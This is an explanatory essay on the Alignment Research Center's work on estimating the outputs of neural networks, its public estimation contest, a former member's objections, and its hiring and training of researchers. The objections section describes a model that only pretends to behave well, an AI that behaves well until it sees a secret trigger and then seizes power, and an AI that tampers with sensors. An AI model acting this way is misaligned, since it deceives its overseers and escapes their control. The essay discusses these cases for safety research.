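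A breaker still can't check everything by calculation, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its researchers say they agree well enough about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work, so a newcomer has to learn this judgment from them.

### An algorithm for random networks

ARC's first successes were with random objects. One problem was to estimate the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of every one of many random boundaries. If each boundary is a test scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this chance is the average of the product of the scores. The algorithm multiplies in one test at a time and approximates the product so far with a simple polynomial. In 2026, ARC developed this approach into fairly general methods for estimating averages of random products.

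The most detailed result is for random neural networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of network. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate one particular network's average output on random inputs. The algorithm uses a form of cumulant propagation, tracking all cumulants up to some order K layer by layer.

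The obvious version of the algorithm can't match sampling on wide networks, because its error stays about the same as width grows. It drops the later terms of an infinite sum, and those terms contain powers of covariances. For two different neurons in a layer of width n, the covariance is typically around 1/√n. With n = 256 that is 1/16, and its square and cube are only 1/256 and 1/4,096, so higher powers soon become negligible. But the covariance of a neuron with itself doesn't shrink as the layer widens, so the dropped terms stay large. This is much the same mistake as treating the two inputs of a AND a as unrelated bits.

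Wu and colleagues fixed this by handling repeated neurons separately and, when K is odd, also tracking one extra number that summarises part of the next order. The squared error then falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When they removed the fixes, the error stopped falling, as their theory predicted.

At width 256, the improved algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they do worse than sampling once K reaches 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth can multiply the error by 16 when K is 4. A wide enough network can offset this for any given depth, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit.

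This failure counts against the algorithm but not against the matching sampling principle, which requires only that *some* estimator works. To disprove the principle, a breaker would have to prove that no estimator works, which is much harder. So although ARC's targets are now precise, many algorithms could fail without disproving its central conjecture.

The algorithm does best on the rare events that motivated the work. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the average it estimates is the probability of an unusually large value. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples take, the algorithm estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. Sampling with that budget would usually produce no such events.

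Random networks may be the easy case, because the dependencies that matter in them are mostly low-order. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work when somebody can choose the last layer's weights freely, since the largest cumulants may then be high-order, as in the XOR circuits. ARC's partial solution is to give the estimator the relevant high-order information as part of the explanation.

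Trained networks are harder still. In the Alignment Research Center's AlgZoo collection, the 432-weight network that the researchers couldn't fully explain gives the right answer 95.3% of the time. They would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network.

ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which an estimate can fail even if it is exactly right. It measures, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. For the network with 10 weights, the researchers counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions, and about 22 for two near-equalities, or 40 in all. They think training plausibly put in at least that many. For a deep network, the same region-by-region check would involve more bits than the weights contain, so it would not count as an explanation.

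### A public contest

In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. ARC started the warm-up round with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers, the depth at which its own method had begun to do worse than sampling. In Phase 1 the depth was 32.

The score for Phase 1 is

squared error in the final layer × fraction of the computing budget used,

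and lower is better. This makes it easy to tell whether an entry beats plain sampling. A sampler that runs the network twice as many times halves its expected squared error but doubles its cost, so its expected score stays the same. The budget is 2.72 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, enough to run the network about 65,000 times at two operations per weight.

According to AIcrowd's *Problem setup*, the evaluator also adds 10¹¹ operations to an entry's count for each second of running time that its counter doesn't cover. If an entry goes over budget on a network, the evaluator uses zeros as its predictions for that network and counts the full budget as used. The correct answers come from large-scale sampling.

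People can also try to break the scoring. ARC warned that contestants could cheat the operation counter, for instance by changing the counts held in memory, and made them responsible for not doing so. AIcrowd announced in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* that useful feedback, including on the cost model, could count towards prizes of $500 to $5,000. Every entry runs on 50 public and 50 private networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed out that one entry used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. That could mean somebody had tuned it to the public set.

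AIcrowd doesn't appear to have published final standings, so it isn't clear whether anyone has beaten sampling by much at depth 32. One contestant's paper, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026), uses the fact that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so it is enough to average over directions and multiply by a known constant. Cubature estimates an average from values at carefully chosen points, so this entry seems to run the network on inputs. The rules allow that, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

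### A former member's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for just over a year and became sceptical of its plans. In three posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he attacks the whole programme rather than a single algorithm. ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its work.

His biggest worry is about which of a model's behaviors need explaining. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains this further. But researchers who accept this as a fact that needs no explanation might treat "the model behaves well when asked" the same way, and would then miss a model that only pretends to behave well. One ARC researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem.

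In 2026 ARC answered that it now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and accepts brute facts only about data from outside. For example, ARC should be able to use a chess network's weights to predict how much less often the network wins after losing its queen, and predict this more accurately than by playing the games. Facts about outside data should be as simple as possible, which rules out "this model always behaves well" because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is much clearer than the one Matolcsi attacked, though ARC conceded that it makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious.

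Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can estimate the probabilities that matter. *Low Probability Estimation* repeats an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048 and then seizes power. Nobody has factored this 617-digit number, so developers can't include the factors in their tests. The chance that a random number of the right length is one of them is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to influence training. ARC acknowledges the problem and thinks it will need more sophisticated methods, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

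Matolcsi asks the reader to imagine giving ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because so many unlikely stories could end that way. ARC's usual reply was that its estimates only need to be as good as what the model itself knows. He tried for a year to understand what that meant and writes that he still can't explain it.

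In 2025 Matolcsi could also point to poor results from ARC's own experiments. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, which oversamples the inputs most likely to trigger the event and then corrects for the oversampling. The 2026 results weaken this objection, since the new algorithm beat every baseline over a wide range of small probabilities. But those results were on random networks, which are far simpler than the trained language models Matolcsi was asking about.

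*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* contains an exchange much like the ones about the vault. ARC hoped to recognise sensor tampering by asking what the cameras would show if the AI had carried out only some of its actions. If the AI faked two cameras, removing half of the fakery leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other not. Honest protection shouldn't produce such a contradiction. Matolcsi's counterexample is a robber who attacks the cameras as well. Removing half of the AI's defences then lets the robber succeed with one camera and fail with the other, so an honest AI appears to have tampered with the sensors. ARC accepts this weakness, and Matolcsi knew of no fix.

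A story was enough to expose that flaw because the proposal was still informal. Matolcsi's strongest mathematical candidate for a counterexample is less decisive. ARC believes that every surprising mathematical pattern has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the pattern. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table with that many rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all at right angles. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple reason why it should be. This is awkward for ARC but doesn't refute its belief, since there may be a simple reason nobody has noticed.

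### Learning from exact targets

Shah couldn't reproduce Christiano's sense of which failure stories were plausible enough, but anyone who knows what XOR does can check that the answer is 0, not ⅛. Newcomers can therefore find many of their own mistakes without a senior colleague. They can also learn from how an error behaves. An error that stays the same as a network gets wider suggests that the method has dropped a term that doesn't shrink. Winer thinks ARC can give problems like this to academics in many fields, each working on the kind of function they know best.

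These problems give much less practice in choosing what to work on. ARC had to decide that random networks were a sensible first step towards trained ones, but a contestant can get an excellent score without considering whether that is true. The XOR family is a reason to worry about it, because a method can do well on typical cases and fail completely on structured ones. Winer admits that ARC's ideas about structure are half-baked. Researchers still have to turn those ideas into exact problems, a skill the contest doesn't teach because it supplies the problem.

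AI may also take over some of the work that people learn to do by working towards exact targets. ARC encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like. It says it can now make progress on some of its core problems by repeatedly improving a well-defined score, and that language models are rapidly getting better at this. It isn't sure that it could learn anything general from a strong entry written mostly by a language model, so later rounds will also have a prize for ARC's favourite algorithmic idea, which people will have to judge.

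## Whom ARC hires and how it tests them

ARC's researchers have to find problems as well as solve them. Since 2021 the group has put more and more weight on mathematics when hiring, and its tests probably measure mathematical ability fairly well. They are less likely to show whether somebody can choose a good problem, which is much harder to test for.

### Criteria from 2021 to 2026

When the Alignment Research Center first advertised for researchers in late 2021, it most wanted people who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like the ones in its report about the vault. Applicants could have a research background in another field or none at all. ARC thought people might fit especially well if they were "creative and generative", and it counted ideas about eliciting latent knowledge in their favour even if the ideas didn't work. It also valued experience in designing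 algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts, and broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, because the group often drew its test cases from those fields. The last quality it listed was having thought a lot about alignment, especially for very powerful AI.

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered internships of one to three months, using the same criteria. The internships paid $15,000 a month and were open to undergraduates, graduate students and anyone considering a career change.

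By June 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a greater need for people with a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science. It said its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so it now welcomed people who knew those fields even if they had never worked on alignment. When a reader asked why ARC had included physics, someone from ARC replied that theoretical physicists seemed to do a similar kind of mathematical problem solving. Probability, computational complexity and discrete mathematics came up often in the work, but applicants only had to be able to learn what they needed from those subjects as they went.

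ARC also suggested that applicants look at its recent problems to see whether they could contribute. Some were purely mathematical, such as questions about filling in the missing entries of a matrix, which ARC described as unusually difficult and well-posed. Others were informal. A lot of the work was somewhere in between, such as repairing the estimator that gave negative averages for squares.

ARC's most detailed recent selection criteria are for the participants it supervises through MATS, a temporary research fellowship. One essential requirement is that applicants are potentially interested in joining ARC full-time by September 2027, so ARC is evidently also recruiting through the programme.

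| | Late 2021 | June 2023 | 2026, for MATS participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Excitement about proposing algorithms and counterexamples | A strong theoretical background | Mathematical maturity, and a background at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university |
| Research record | Not needed | Needed only to go straight into a permanent job | Not on the list |
| Interest in alignment | Having thought about it a lot was a plus | Earlier work on it was unnecessary | Interest in ARC's higher-level agenda is essential |
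| Open-ended work | Having one's own ideas about the vault problem was a plus | New members would help to shape the research | Doing productive research without formal problem statements is preferred |

ARC seems to have changed its mind about the last item in the table. Another version of the MATS page lists the ability to work without formal problem statements as essential, because ARC's researchers spend much of their time looking for the correct formalisation of a problem or working towards a goal that isn't yet clear. That version is probably older, since it lists Eric Neyman as a mentor and he is no longer on ARC's staff page. ARC gives no reason for the change. It may have more well-defined problems to hand out now that it is trying to beat sampling, or it may have found that too few applicants could show this ability. The current page also requires applicants to be good at communicating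 about technical topics, which the other version didn't.

ARC has remained open to newcomers to alignment, as long as they are interested in the reasons for its work, and it has preferred people who can work in Berkeley. It advertised the same salary range, $150,000 to $400,000, in 2021 and 2023. Counterexamples are still part of the work, and one of the projects ARC offers MATS participants is to find them for existing algorithm proposals.

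The people ARC has hired exceed its minimum qualifications. At least four of the five current full-time researchers have doctorates, including Winer, a former postdoctoral physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Neyman came to ARC from a doctoral programme at Columbia. George Robinson, a former member, had been a doctoral student in number theory at Oxford. A talented undergraduate can apply, but would probably compete with people like these.

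ARC is also tentatively accepting expressions of interest from automation engineers, who would use AI to automate its research, but it has no concrete timeline for hiring any.

### Interviews, puzzles and a day on site

In the first round, applicants had a series of one- to two-hour interviews and then a paid, day-long work sample. The archived version of the advertisement on ARC's own site describes a single two-hour remote interview followed by a day on site. In both versions, ARC preferred to add a longer trial if the applicant could manage one.

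In 2023 the process had three stages:

1. a three-hour take-home test with mathematics and computer science puzzles
2. a half-hour phone call about non-technical matters
3. a one-day interview on site

ARC paid candidates for their time when logistically possible and aimed to decide within six weeks. It planned to hire more or fewer people depending on how strong the applications were. By January 2024 it had paused hiring.

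A reader of the 2023 post asked whether ARC wanted people at the level of mathematical olympiads, the top competitions for school students, or just people who could handle graduate-level material. ARC replied that its test questions varied but were generally easier than olympiad problems, and that graduates with a relevant background should find them accessible. It cared more about research ability than about solving self-contained problems under time pressure, so it also considered other signals, such as a candidate's research record. But it conceded that "assessing research ability is unfortunately very hard".

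ARC said it was open to people with no research record, but those applicants lack one of the best signals for judging them. ARC therefore has to rely more on the puzzles and interviews, even though it admits that the puzzles don't measure quite what it wants. It has dealt with this partly by hiring people temporarily first. In 2023 it expected to offer permanent jobs straight away only to people with what it called a legible research track record, and it still sets significantly higher requirements for anyone who wants to skip the temporary stage.

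MATS applicants go through a longer process. They submit a general application, then choose particular mentors' projects and complete an evaluation for their track, which is theory for ARC. After a central review, mentors can add their own evaluations before the final interviews. For the theory track, MATS cares less about an applicant's field than about a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, ideally in writing that the selectors can read. It also wants people who will stay with a problem when finding the right formalisation is part of the work. A piece of writing is probably better evidence of this than a timed puzzle, because the applicant had to decide what to write about.

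ARC doesn't appear to have published its puzzles, the tasks for its day on site, or its extra evaluations for MATS applicants, so it's unclear whether it ever gives candidates a flawed algorithm and asks for a counterexample, though that would be an obvious test.

### The 2022 contest as a test of fit

ARC has published more about another test, its early 2022 contest for proposals to solve the vault problem. Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find potential hires. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 207* described it as secretly a way to get people learning about ARC's ideas and to see who might suit alignment research. ARC said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it was willing to pay for ideas it had already had.

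An entry won at least $5,000 if it survived all the counterexamples ARC had listed, even if it didn't solve the problem. ARC offered up to $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. An entrant could also act as the breaker by describing a broad category of approaches and giving a new counterexample that ruled out all of them.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The number, quality and similarity of the entries surprised ARC. Most explored approaches the group had also considered.

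This was a modest research result but a more encouraging test of fit, since many people outside the group could evidently do a builder's work well enough to reach the same ideas. Some of the similarity may have come from the report, though, because everyone had read the same list of failed proposals and could see the obvious gaps.

ARC warned that failing to win "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal", because some entries had interesting ideas but could not handle an old counterexample. It also admitted making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

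At least one winner of ARC's ELK contest, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $10,000 for a proposal by Hilton and $5,000 for another by Hilton and Holly Mandel. Hilton had a doctorate and experience at OpenAI, so ARC might well have hired him without the contest. ARC doesn't seem to have published how many other entrants it interviewed or hired.

The contest could also reach people who would never have sent in a job application. One winner wrote in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's announcement that they had been on the LessWrong forum for about a month and hadn't expected an award. Karnofsky said ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. A machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience seemed to be doing this. After two hours of reading, he had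 two strategies and no counterexamples to them. He concluded that he must have misunderstood something and didn't want to waste ARC's time by submitting them. Somebody from ARC told him the group would like to see them.

### How long a good candidate should take

An ARC researcher, whom Astral Codex Ten identifies as Mark Xu, told prospective entrants how much time they might need. He would consider someone new to alignment with a technical background, such as a degree in mathematics or computer science, a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they could come up with a decent proposal after about 30 hours. They would spend roughly 10 hours on the report, 10 on clearing up confusions, perhaps by asking questions, and 10 on looking for a proposal. He would consider someone who had already thought a lot about alignment a potentially good researcher if they managed it in 2 to 8 hours. He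 expected many existing alignment researchers to need less than an hour.

Xu added that the benchmark works in only one direction. Somebody who meets it might be a good alignment researcher, but he did not claim that a good researcher would meet it. Some invented numbers show how a test can be like this. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 technical newcomers would make good researchers. Thirty of those 100 reach a decent proposal within 30 hours, and so do 18 of the other 900. Then

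P(good | reaches a proposal) = 30 / (30 + 18) ≈ 63%

P(good | doesn't) = 70 / (70 + 882) ≈ 7%.

Passing the test raises the chance that a newcomer is good from 10% to 63%, while failing lowers it only to 7%. 70% of good newcomers fail. Astral Codex Ten shared the benchmark with its readers without Xu's warning, which is unfortunate because discouraged newcomers need that warning most.

Three people with some connection to ARC or its founder reported their own hours.

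| Person | Background | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Next to no formal technical education, but many conversations about AI safety, including with Christiano | 20–30 hours in all | Proposals that would have won $15,000 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Computer science degree, and co-author of the report | An estimated 10 hours to read it and 10 to develop an idea | By her estimate, about an even chance of a $5,000 prize |
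| Rohin Shah | A lot of computer science, machine learning and alignment | About 5 hours to get to know the report and 1 to find an idea | A rough proposal with its own counterexample |

Karnofsky's case shows how much a test's result can depend on its time limit, since he would have failed one with a limit of 15 hours. After 10 to 15 hours, he understood the problem fairly well but didn't think he was clearly on track for a prize. He then spent about as long again, much of it away from his desk and some of it feeling like leisure, and produced proposals worth $15,000 in prize money, which he couldn't accept because he was on the board. He also said he wasn't excited about his proposals as substantive progress on alignment, so a proposal can be good enough to win without being research that its author would want to pursue.

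Cotra's figures are her estimate of the time she would have needed if someone had handed her the finished report. She actually spent about 100 hours working on the report, mostly making it accessible. In that time she came up with the seed of one idea, which took less than half an hour, but she never had time to develop it. An even chance of a prize after 20 hours works out to 40 hours per $5,000 prize, or $125 an hour, and she thought the larger prizes made the true figure significantly higher.

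The hour Shah spent coming up with a proposal is the closest match to what Xu expected of an existing researcher. ARC credits him with both the proposal, which was about predicting hypothetical sensors, and a counterexample to it. But the proposal wasn't very clean, and Christiano clarified it a good deal afterwards. Shah hadn't checked whether it would survive all the counterexamples known at the time, so it might not have met the standard for a prize. He relied heavily on his background to understand the report and find the counterexample, but didn't feel that he drew on it much when coming up with the proposal.

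Xu's 30 hours were meant for newcomers, and none of these people was one. Cotra called it an unfair advantage that she got to talk to Christiano a lot, and Karnofsky had talked to him too. People who spent 30 hours without making progress were also less likely to write about it. The reports therefore make the benchmark for experienced people look reasonable, but they provide very little evidence about whether 30 hours is right for a newcomer with a mathematics degree. Xu didn't explain where the number came from, or how good a "decent" proposal has to be.

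### Which parts of the skill these tests measure

The take-home puzzles test whether a candidate can solve a problem someone else has stated. ARC's current work requires a lot of this ability, and someone who couldn't follow the calculations with XOR or cumulants would struggle, however good their taste in problems.

But a puzzle has to come with a problem statement, so it can't easily show how someone works when the problem hasn't been stated. Three hours is also very short by ARC's own standards. Xu allowed a newcomer 20 hours just to understand the vault problem, and Shah needed about five. Even a full day on site would be too short to test a newcomer on that problem unless they had already studied the report, which is perhaps one reason ARC recommended it to applicants.

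The contest tested more of the work than puzzles do. Entrants had to turn a loose idea into a definite method and recognise when an old counterexample already defeated it. They could also send ARC a rough outline and, if there was time, get feedback, for example that the proposal might qualify but needed to be clearer about a particular issue. Researchers who work by having their proposals broken have to take a lot of criticism, and this feedback let ARC see how entrants responded to it, which puzzles don't test.

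However, ARC had already made many of the decisions that require taste. It had chosen the problem, collected the counterexamples, and told entrants that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough. An entrant could win without asking whether eliciting latent knowledge was worth working on. The contest was also too short, at six weeks, to show whether someone gives up on a failing idea at the right moment. Christiano took about two years to change his mind about iterated amplification.

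A person with good research taste might even be less likely to apply. One reader of the 2023 hiring post said they hadn't engaged much with ARC's recent work because *Formalizing the presumption of independence* had not convinced them that its open problems were useful or interesting. The paper mentioned possible applications to machine learning only briefly, in the last appendix. The reader found it hard to say why anyone should drop other work for these problems, except by deferring to a vision that ARC hadn't yet set out. ARC called this a reasonable opinion and agreed that it needed to explain publicly why the work would be valuable. Asking whether a problem deserves the effort before trying to solve it is a large part of research taste, but the reader would have earned no credit for it in the puzzles or the prizes.

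## Supervision, visits and daily work

Most of ARC's researchers start as temporary visitors, so the group is usually training people while it decides whether to hire them. ARC has described the arrangements in job advertisements and in its terms for MATS participants, and a few people who visited or stayed on have written about them.

### Check-ins and group meetings

In 2023, according to the Alignment Research Center, members of the theory team worked alone most of the time and checked in often with a research adviser, for example twice a week. They typically began by breaking a research problem into smaller pieces.

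Two check-ins a week would fit Xu's rule of thumb that researchers should start to worry after about three days on one step. A researcher who spent Monday to Wednesday polishing a definition would have to show it to the adviser on Thursday, and the adviser could ask for a case in which it matters. This purpose is a guess, since ARC doesn't describe what happened in the check-ins.

The team also spent a significant part of its time deciding what to work on, often at a weekly group meeting, and it wanted new members to help. Of the routines ARC has described, this one would most clearly have given newcomers practice in choosing problems. The team had three permanent members and at most three temporary ones, so a newcomer would have found it hard to stay quiet. Visitors could hear Christiano argue for one direction over another every week, but they would probably leave before anyone knew whether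 he was right.

### What fits into ten weeks

Visits in 2023 lasted one to three months. The Alignment Research Center now offers them year-round, usually for ten weeks, though it can be flexible about the length. It says most team members join this way because a visit lets both sides make sure they are a good fit.

Ten weeks is about 50 working days, so a visitor who took Xu's four steps in order and spent at most three days on each would complete the loop at least four times. That is reasonable practice at proposing and breaking algorithms, but ten weeks is much too short for the slower judgements. The vault problem had taken ARC about nine months by the time Xu summed up its progress, and Christiano once spent three months on a single case. A visitor could therefore do excellent work on a badly chosen problem and leave before anyone noticed.

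### The terms for MATS participants

ARC gives the most detail about supervision in its offer to the winter 2026 cohort of MATS. Participants work in ARC's Berkeley office, each with the mentor who best suits their skills and interests. They meet that mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. ARC expects a typical participant to spend about 25% of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

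If participants work 40 hours a week for ten weeks, the 25% of their time they spend with people other than their mentor would come to about 100 hours, compared with 10 to 30 hours with the mentor. They therefore probably learn a lot from these other people, some of whom are also newcomers. ARC also encourages participants to work with outside researchers whose expertise it could use.

The mentor suggests projects, and the mentor and participant choose one that suits both ARC's goals and the participant's preferences. Most participants work on several projects during their stay, and some have more than one mentor. Working on several projects lets participants see more than one idea fail and makes them less likely to spend the whole visit on one that won't work.

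Most projects are theoretical. A participant might develop an algorithm for estimating a network's average output, or spend the time "coming up with counterexamples to existing algorithm proposals". ARC also has questions about the limits of broad classes of approaches, which resemble Christiano's first step of trying to rule out a whole class with one story of how it fails. In a smaller number, participants implement an algorithm to see how well it performs, or study how ARC's methods could be used to produce aligned AI.

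Looking for a counterexample seems like a good first job because the newcomer has to learn exactly what an algorithm does without having to invent one. If the target is precisely defined, anybody can check the result. Someone who succeeds will also understand why the next version looks the way it does. But a more senior person has already decided that the algorithm was worth breaking.

### Two weeks at the whiteboard

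*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, written in December 2025, describes a visit that came about through Mike Winer. He and the guest had talked at a workshop on AI and physics. Winer later came to Yale to speak about his work with ARC, and over pizza he suggested the visit.

ARC gave the guest some "mini-research projects" from its wider agenda that suited a statistical physicist. Day to day, the work was arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard about how to solve a hard combinatorics problem. The researchers had their own projects, met regularly to deal with bottlenecks, published papers and gave talks. To the guest, this looked very similar to a university computer science lab.

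The guest had known about eliciting latent knowledge for years and thought it made philosophical sense, but had trouble turning it into experiments on existing models. Beating random sampling was easier to start on because people can try it on toy problems. ARC's change of goal has probably made short visits more useful, since a physicist can now start on part of the work without first spending 20 hours on a long report.

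ARC's office is in Constellation, a co-working space in Berkeley that houses fifteen to twenty AI safety organisations and serves breakfast, lunch and dinner. The guest deliberately sat at different tables and enjoyed how open the conversations were. ARC has only five full-time researchers, so much of what a newcomer hears about alignment over lunch must come from people who work elsewhere.

### From intern to mentor

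Eric Neyman is the best-documented example of someone who came for a short stay and remained. He was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Columbia when he first interned at ARC in 2022. In an undated comment on the EA Forum, he wrote that he had interned for four to five months and would soon start full-time. He felt lucky to have found work that was about as interesting to him as any in the world and about the most useful he could do.

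Neyman co-wrote a major ARC paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, in the year he first interned. Three years later he wrote the post in which ARC adopted the goal of beating sampling, and he was also mentoring MATS participants. He is no longer listed on the staff page.

It is hard to tell how much of Neyman's judgement he learned at ARC. He wrote his doctoral thesis under Tim Roughgarden, a well-known theorist, and his own website describes it as about reasoning under uncertainty when information, communication or computation is limited. ARC's estimators have to produce good estimates with limited computation, so he had already worked for years on a similar problem when he arrived.

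Winer joined by a different route. When he invited the physicist to Berkeley in 2025, he was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton with an official affiliation to ARC. He now works at ARC full-time and is also a mentor. Some people also contribute from outside. ARC recommends an undergraduate thesis by Gabe Wu, a former intern, on estimators that go through a network layer by layer and replace each layer with the best-fitting model from a simple family.

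People whose visits went well are more likely to appear in ARC's publications, so these careers don't show what usually happens to visitors. David Matolcsi, by contrast, still couldn't explain after a year at ARC what his colleagues meant by "what the model itself knows". ARC may have failed to teach him the idea, or the idea may not have been clear enough to teach.

### Learning by conversation

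Xu writes at the top of *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* that most of the content came out of extensive conversations with Christiano. This is the most direct evidence of how ARC's method passes from one person to another. The two were ARC's whole research staff at the end of 2021, so Xu had a large share of Christiano's attention.

Xu also says he wrote the essay because he thought the existing accounts lacked detail. Christiano's own essay and the methodology section of the report on the vault describe the basic loop, but say little about what one does besides "propose solutions" and "generate counterexamples". Xu could supply much of that detail because he had talked it through with Christiano. This fits Shah's experience of reading the rules, questioning their author and still being unable to reproduce his intuitions.

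The line doesn't describe how the conversations went. Christiano may have explained the four modes, or Xu may have worked them out by watching him. Xu's several pages of advice open with an altered dialogue from a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, in which a teacher says that nobody knows how people learn to invent algorithms. The teacher adds that books of advice won't make anyone a famous playwright and that the rest is a mystery.

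Some of the method can still be conveyed in writing. In Xu's example with two cameras, he originally wrote that "x OR y" would be a bad way to report whether the diamond is there. A reader asked whether he had meant "x AND y", and he had. A stranger could correct him because he had specified the example completely. If Xu had misjudged whether a failure story was plausible, a reader would have had much more trouble showing it.

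Teaching by conversation may get harder if ARC grows as quickly as Christiano expects. According to *Returning to ARC*, he also works for the US government one day a week. If each of the five researchers took on two newcomers, many of the newcomers would learn the method from somebody other than Christiano, perhaps from somebody who had only recently learned it.

### Learning a group's blind spots

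People who pick up a mentor's taste may also pick up the mentor's mistakes. In the comment about his internship, Neyman said he weakly believed that the effective altruism community in Berkeley made it harder for him to have original thoughts. Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can, and many of its Berkeley members work on AI safety. He suggested this might be because he was spending too little time alone, or because there was a "party line" about which opinions were right.

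Neyman also thought the community had an unhealthy status hierarchy, which he attributed to everyone having similar goals. His college friends had all valued different things, so it made no sense to ask which of them ranked highest. In Berkeley, people agreed on what mattered and therefore on who was good at it. He was writing about the community around ARC, not ARC itself. He thought the job was worth these drawbacks, but wrote that he hadn't yet figured out how to handle them.

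Commenting on *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, aysja raised a similar worry about shared offices, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had argued that the best ideas usually sound bad at first, and that people in a co-working space laugh at them until whoever had the idea switches to something more plausible that will never matter. ARC works in a co-working space, and its researchers look for flaws in each other's ideas as part of their job. The builder-breaker loop gives some protection, though, because a breaker can't reject an idea by ridiculing it and has to describe a case in which it fails.

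### How this differs from a doctorate

ARC has compared its work to academic research in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, and its 2025 guest made a similar comparison. The daily routine seems close to a doctoral student's. The bigger differences are in how long it lasts and who judges the result.

| | A visit to ARC | A typical American doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About ten weeks | Five years or more |
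| Supervision | At least weekly for MATS participants | Often weekly, but it varies a lot |
| Choice of problem | Made with a mentor, within ARC's agenda | Made with an adviser, usually within the adviser's field |
| Teaching | No courses that ARC has described | Courses and qualifying exams |
| Judges of the work | The group that may hire the visitor | A thesis committee, and referees elsewhere |
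| Result | Possibly a job | A degree |

A doctoral student can graduate with work the adviser finds dull if the examiners like it, but a visitor who wants a job at ARC has to impress people who have staked their careers on one agenda. This could discourage visitors from asking whether the agenda is right, although ARC does send readers to Matolcsi's criticisms. Most of the current staff finished a doctorate before they joined, so for them ARC supplemented ordinary research training.

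The largest gap in the record is how mentors respond when a newcomer proposes a flawed algorithm. They might supply the counterexample or ask questions until the newcomer finds it. Asking questions is slower but probably teaches more. ARC hasn't said which it prefers, or how often newcomers get to break a senior researcher's proposal.

ARC also hasn't explained why some visits end without an offer. In 2023 it expected about half to end that way. Some of those visitors may have preferred another job or wanted to finish a degree, and others may not have been good enough at the work. If most chose to leave, the visits are little evidence of how hard the method is to learn, but if ARC turned most of them down, ten weeks of close supervision often wasn't enough to learn it well.

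### Working with language models

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. So far this means researchers use AI extensively. He wants to go further, and advertised for an automation lead to build better tools, make the group's use of AI more systematic, secure access to models and computing power, and generally make sure ARC automates itself as quickly as possible. ARC has also expressed tentative interest in automation engineers, who would do similar work.

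Christiano doesn't expect this to happen to all research at once. He describes a period when AI speeds everything up without making people obsolete, but its strategic decisions and conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. Human judgement would then limit the pace of research even more than it does now, and taste would be the most valuable thing a newcomer could learn.

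The trouble is that newcomers have been learning on work that AI does well. A subproblem small and clear enough for a ten-week visitor is usually clear enough for a language model. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given its model. In their analysis of the release, *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the figure to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which is less than ARC paid an intern for a month in 2022.

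AI also gives breakers more to check. A commenter on Christiano's post, who had entered ARC's contest, shared a summary written by the language model Fable. It describes a tool that supposedly gives an exact account of the 432-weight AlgZoo network that ARC couldn't fully explain. According to the summary, the tool calculates an accuracy of 0.953019 from the weights, and sampling gives exactly the same accuracy.

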